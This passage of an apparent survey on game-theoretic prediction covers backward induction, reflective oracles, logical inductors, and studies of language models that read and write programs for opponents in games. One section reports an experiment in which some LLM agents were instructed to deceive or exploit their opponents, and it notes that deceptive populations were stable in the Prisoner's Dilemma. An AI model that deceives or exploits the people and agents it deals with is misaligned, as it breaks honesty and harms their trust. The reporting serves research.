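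The argument relies on what Fiona would do at move 2, which she reaches only if Alan makes a move that the argument rules out. Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued that if Fiona knows everything that Alan is supposed to know, she can't reach move 2 and still believe in common knowledge of rationality. The assumption would then fail at exactly the points where backward induction uses it.

Others, including Binmore and Robert Stalnaker, accept that the assumption is coherent but deny that it leads to backward induction. Joseph Halpern illustrates Stalnaker's view with a game of three moves, by Ann, Bob and then Ann again. Both players get 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if Bob stops, 0 if Ann stops at her second move, and 3 if nobody stops. Both therefore want to continue to the end, which is also the backward induction outcome. But suppose Bob expects Ann to stop at once, and would be so surprised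 if she continued that he would think she might also stop at her second move. Stopping could then be rational for him. If Ann knows that he would stop, she stops at once, because that gets her 2 instead of 1. Both players are rational, and this can be common knowledge, yet they miss the outcome that both prefer.

Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. His result is consistent with Stalnaker's because the two rest on different assumptions about how players respond to surprising moves. Backward induction follows if players keep expecting rational choices whatever has happened so far, but it need not follow if a surprising move can change what they expect.

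Knowing the opponent's source code settles part of this question. A program specifies what it would do after every history, including those it would never bring about, so an agent that can predict the program doesn't have to guess how it would continue. But if the opponent makes a move that its code rules out, the agent might attribute the move to a one-off fault in the machine and keep trusting the code, or it might conclude that it has been reading the wrong program. In the second case, it is in Bob's position and has to decide what to expect next.

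## Approximating these beliefs with limited computing power

A real agent has no reflective oracle and must eventually stop calculating and act. Some researchers have designed algorithms whose guesses provably converge on the ideal beliefs, but these are far too slow to use. Others have trained neural networks to predict agents from their code or past moves. These networks run on ordinary computers, but there is almost no guarantee that their predictions are right.

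### Searching for a reflective oracle

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* supplies what the existence proof for reflective oracles lacks, a search that converges on one. It works through a numbered list of all possible questions to the oracle. At stage k, a guess covers the first k questions and gives each one a probability of the answer 1, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). The search tests a guess as follows:

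1. It runs the programs in the first k questions for at most k steps each.
2. When a program asks one of these k questions, the search answers with the guessed probability, except that it stops the program with a small probability of 2^(−k).
3. When a program asks any other question, the search stops it.
4. The search adds up the probability of each output. It rejects the guess if, for example, a program outputs 1 with probability above the threshold in a question but the guessed answer isn't 1.

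Stopping programs early can only lower the probabilities of their outputs, so the test never rejects a rounded version of a true reflective oracle. The test also always finishes.

If a guess passes, the search extends it to stage k + 1 by adding a question and doubling the precision. The extension may change each earlier answer by at most 2^(−k−1). If no extension passes, the search goes back and tries a different guess. It never runs out of guesses, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many guesses, so the search returns to each stage only finitely often. The search therefore settles on one infinite sequence of guesses, whose limit is a reflective oracle.

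Nobody can tell from the current guess whether it has settled. Suppose the first question is whether the liar program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, the liar needs ten steps to run, and the search tries the answer 0 first. In stages 1 to 9 the liar has not finished, so nothing rules out 0 and the guess looks steady. At stage 10 the liar finishes and only the answer 1/2 passes, so the guess was wrong by 1/2 for nine stages. An answer that started at 0 can have moved by at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 1/1024, which is just short of 1/2, so the search has to go back to stage 1.

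If the search never again went back beyond stage k, the later moves would add up to at most 2^(−k), which would bound the error. But a program can't tell when this bound holds, because it can detect that a sequence of guesses has failed but can't confirm that the sequence never will.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve this, because no program can calculate a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. If one could, we could write a program T that uses it to estimate the probability that the oracle answers yes to "does T output 1 with probability above 1/2?" T outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T always stops and never flips a coin, so the oracle must answer this question with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which answer the oracle gives. T then does the opposite, so the oracle's answer is wrong, which is a contradiction. This is the same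 argument as for program D, and it rules out any computable estimate with a known error below 1/2.

The search is also hopelessly slow. At stage 10 there are already more than 10^30 possible guesses.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the search to programs with more than two outputs by adding tests that keep each program's cutoffs consistent with a total of 1. The Thompson samplers described earlier then become limit-computable too, so there are limit-computable strategies that converge to ε-best responses in any computable game. However, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that searches for an hour before each move. The guesses converge separately for each history, and every round brings a new history with new questions, so such an agent could be acting on unsettled guesses in every round.

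Two agents that run the same search have the same oracle in the limit, but they have the same guesses only if they stop at the same stage. In a game where both win by showing the same side of a coin, one agent might stop while the guess favours heads, and the other might stop after the search has gone back and switched to tails.

### A market in statements about programs

Another approach is to drop the exact oracle and work out what a reasoner should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian is already certain of it.

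*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The statements can be about programs, such as "this program outputs heads on input 12". Meanwhile, a slow process proves more and more statements.

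The traders in this market are programs that decide what to buy and sell each day. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a fixed limit but its possible gains don't. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

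Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives every such trader a budget, then looks for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. The traders' orders must change continuously as prices change, so a fixed-point theorem shows that such prices exist, as in the existence proof for reflective oracles. Unlike that proof, this one comes with a procedure that computes each day's prices in finite time.

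Many guarantees follow from the requirement. If a program only ever outputs heads or tails, the prices of "it outputs heads on input n" and "it outputs tails on input n" add up to about 1 for large n, even before anyone has run the program on that input. If the outputs can't be predicted quickly, the prices approach the frequencies of the outputs. For example, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.1. An agent could use such prices when it has its opponent's code but not enough time to work out what the code does.

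A logical inductor can also price statements about its own prices, such as "the price of this statement on day n is below 0.8", with a separate statement for each day n.

- If the price is 0.6, the statement is true, and a trader gains 0.4 by buying a share.
- If the price is 0.9, the statement is false, and a trader gains 0.9 by selling one.

If the prices kept straying from 0.8, a trader that did this every day would make unlimited profits, so the prices must converge to 0.8. The trader would need to buy just below 0.8 and sell just above it, but its orders have to change continuously with the price. They therefore shrink to zero as the price approaches 0.8, which leaves no more profit to make. A reflective oracle deals with the liar by answering at random exactly at the threshold, while the market's price only approaches the threshold.

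Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The current price may therefore be far from its final value, much like the current guess in the search for an oracle. But a logical inductor at least has a standard to meet before its prices settle, since no efficient trader can keep profiting from its mistakes.

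### Market reasoners in a game

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions, so suppose we add a simple rule that turns its prices into moves in repeated matching pennies. The matcher shows heads when the price of "the mismatcher shows heads in this round" is above 1/2. The mismatcher shows heads when the price of "the matcher shows heads in this round" is below 1/2. Both agents read their prices from the same market.

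If the first price kept returning to 0.6, the matcher would show heads in those rounds. Traders would learn to buy shares in the matcher showing heads, pushing the price of those shares towards 1. The mismatcher would then show tails, so traders could profit by selling the shares priced at 0.6. The same reasoning applies to prices below 1/2 and to the other price, so both prices approach 1/2. These are the equilibrium forecasts, although neither agent randomizes; each move depends on tiny differences in price that no efficient trader can exploit.

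The argument works only if both agents use the same market. If the mismatcher had its own market with far more computing power, it might calculate the matcher's prices exactly and win nearly every round. In a game where both agents win by showing the same side, prices near 1 and near 0 are both consistent, so using a market leaves the same equilibrium selection problem as using an oracle.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) deals with decisions directly. It defines "boundedly rational inductive agents" and proves that when two of them learn to play a game, each eventually gets at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this payoff is 1, but the agents can also learn to cooperate and get 3 each, whereas fictitious play always ends in defection. They play the game many times, but their cooperation doesn't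 depend on threats to punish a defector in later rounds.

In matching pennies, the guarantee is empty because the maximin payoff is 0. The theorem also concerns only payoffs, so it doesn't show that either agent's beliefs about the other are accurate.

### Language models as readers of code

Large language models can predict what a program will do from its source code, without running it or proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well they do this with 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. A model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check.

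They also rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour. In one version they replaced the class names, which can reveal a strategy. In another they scrambled every name in the code. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the twelve models, when answering directly or after writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini reason before answering by default.

| Model | Original | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
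|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1, with reasoning | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, direct | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, with reasoning | 83.0% | 80.1% | 75.9% |
| Mistral Small, direct | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |
| Mistral Small, with reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

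The better models follow the logic of the code, since they do almost as well without meaningful names. Qwen 2.5 Coder depends on the names much more, especially when it answers directly. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably score higher.

This tests whether beliefs are accurate, which is rare in this field. But it covers only the easy case, where the opponent always cooperates, so the program doesn't have to reason about how the opponent predicts it. The answers are also yes or no, while an agent in matching pennies needs a probability.

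The models did significantly worse on programs that make random choices, though some of the gap may be unavoidable. For example, a program that defects with probability 0.05 in each round cooperates in all ten rounds about 60% of the time. If the correct answer comes from a single run, even a model that understands the program perfectly will get it wrong about 40% of the time.

### Language models that write programs for each other

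Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten stages, two agents based on Kimi-K2 each wrote a Python program, and the programs then played ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program received the other's source code as input. Before writing the next program, an agent could study the other's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

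They repeated this with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid picking up coins. A player gets 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points whenever the other player takes one.

In both games, the programs made the most use of the opponent's code in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler variants of tit-for-tat, which only need the history of moves. But the agents still paid attention to each other's code. When another language model, GPT-4o, judged how each program related to the opponent's previous one, it found a link in all but 9.9% of cases. So the agents now did most of the reading, rather than the programs they wrote. An agent that works this way responds to the opponent's previous program, so its prediction is right only if the opponent doesn't change much.

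Agents with instructions to deceive tried more tricks, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate an evolving population of the three types. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

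They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but that term is too strong. A program equilibrium has to hold up against every possible program, and the simulation compares only three sets of instructions given to one model, so a fourth might well beat all of them. The results describe how the agents play but don't measure what they believed about each other.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to calculate best responses. They start from the problem that most trained agents are neural networks, whose weights make very poor source code. A network's hidden units can be put in a different order without changing what it does, so two identical agents can look completely different. And a network that takes another network's weights as input has to be large enough to hold them, while the other network has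 to be large enough to hold the first. Their agents are therefore readable programs, and o4-mini does the reading and writing:

1. It reads the second agent's program and writes a reply for the first agent.
2. The reply runs against the second agent's program. Error messages and a record of the play go back to the model, which revises the reply several times.
3. The agents swap roles, and the second agent gets a new program in the same way.
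4. After a fixed number of turns, the method returns whichever pair of programs had the highest total payoff.

Lin and colleagues tested this on three games in which both agents always get the same payoff. The hardest for ordinary learners is the Climbing Game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Middle** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In all three games the programs reached the best outcome, which is 11 for each agent in this game, almost at once. That is impressive but a little suspicious, because a series of best replies can lead to a worse outcome. If the second agent starts by choosing at random, the first agent's best reply is Bottom. The second agent's best reply to Bottom is Centre, the first agent's best reply to Centre is Middle, and the agents would stay there with 7 each. Perhaps the starting program helped, or perhaps o4-mini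 picked the largest number in the table, which requires no prediction of the other agent.

The fourth test was harder. Two agents had to move around a grid and collect food together, and finishing sooner earned a higher payoff. Some attempts came close to the best known result of about 0.554, but the average went up and down and got worse in later steps. The method returned the programs from step 16.

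Taking turns avoids the loop of mutual prediction because one program stays fixed while the other is written. The finished programs don't read each other. Taking turns works when the agents have the same goal, but in matching pennies they could go on replacing their programs forever. Picking the pair of programs with the highest total payoff wouldn't help either, since the total is always 1. So this experiment also tests how the agents play, and it tests stability only in games where stability is easy to achieve.

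### Networks that learn from moves alone

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple random program. The program has one probability of cooperating in the first round and four others for later rounds, one for each possible result of the previous round. The agent's only input is the full history of the game so far, so it is not told which kind of opponent it has.

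The researchers used two training methods, a standard kind of reinforcement learning and a rough version of the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues. In the second method, a network predicts everything in the game, including the agent's own next action. To choose a move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds after each possible action and shifts its predicted action probabilities slightly towards the better one. An expected gain of 10 points raises the odds of an action by only about 11%. The network then trains on the new games, so its next predictions include the shift. This repeats for 30 phases.

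With both methods and ten random starts, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. But when they trained only against each other, they ended up defecting. They also defected when told at the start of each game exactly which simple program they faced, or that they faced another learner.

The second variation is surprising because more information made the result worse. Weis and colleagues explain it by breaking the training into steps. An agent adapts during the game if it has to work out who its opponent is. When they froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. An agent that knows its opponent from the start doesn't need to adapt, so the other agent has no adaptation to exploit.

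The last step was less reliable with standard reinforcement learning. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting.

Weis and colleagues also analyse where their second method can settle. In a "predictive equilibrium", each network predicts as well as it can the games that its own predictions help to produce. They prove that an equilibrium exists if networks only have to be at a point where small adjustments don't improve their predictions, or if agents can randomise over networks. A network at such a point may still predict badly, because a larger adjustment might help. If the networks' predictions are perfect, the agents are in a subjective embedded equilibrium, but the proof assumes that each agent expects the worst possible payoff from any action it never takes. Training doesn't give a network this expectation, so a real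 network might predict a higher payoff from an untried action, and the agent might still never try it.

The experiments measure payoffs and rates of cooperation, but not how accurately the agents predict their opponents. The agents do adapt sensibly to different opponents, which would be hard without some ability to predict them.

### Signs of a bad approximation

Since no general method can show how close an approximation is, a modeller has to look for signs that it is bad.

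One warning sign is that predictions keep changing as the agent calculates for longer. If a predictor of the mismatcher's move gives heads after one minute, tails after two and heads after three, it is probably going round the loop one step at a time. Swings that shrink are much less worrying, since a logical inductor's price for a self-referring statement can also move back and forth on its way to the threshold. But steady predictions don't prove much, as the nine quiet stages in the search for an oracle show.

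A predictor may also change its answer when someone rewrites the code without changing its behavior. Average scores can hide this. When all the names were scrambled, o4-mini's score fell only 3.4 points, from 87.6% to 84.2%. But if it got different programs wrong each time, it could have changed its answer on as many as 28.2% of them. It would be better to report how many individual answers change.

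The most direct test is to freeze the agent and train an opponent to beat it. In matching pennies, an opponent should win about half the time against an agent that predicts and randomises well. Winning 60 rounds out of 100 is two standard deviations above chance, and a few hundred more rounds would show whether the opponent has found a pattern. In other games, it can be harder to say what the opponent should earn. Weis and colleagues trained new agents against frozen ones in a game where mutual cooperation earns 1 per round. The new agents earned about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with standard reinforcement learning. The researchers couldn't tell whether the second frozen agent was easier to exploit or its opponent was better at exploiting. The second opponent's play was irregular, which suggests that it had found weaknesses particular to that network.

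Passing this test shows only that an agent can withstand the opponents trained against it. A logical inductor is guaranteed to withstand every efficient trader in the long run, but no trained network has such a guarantee.
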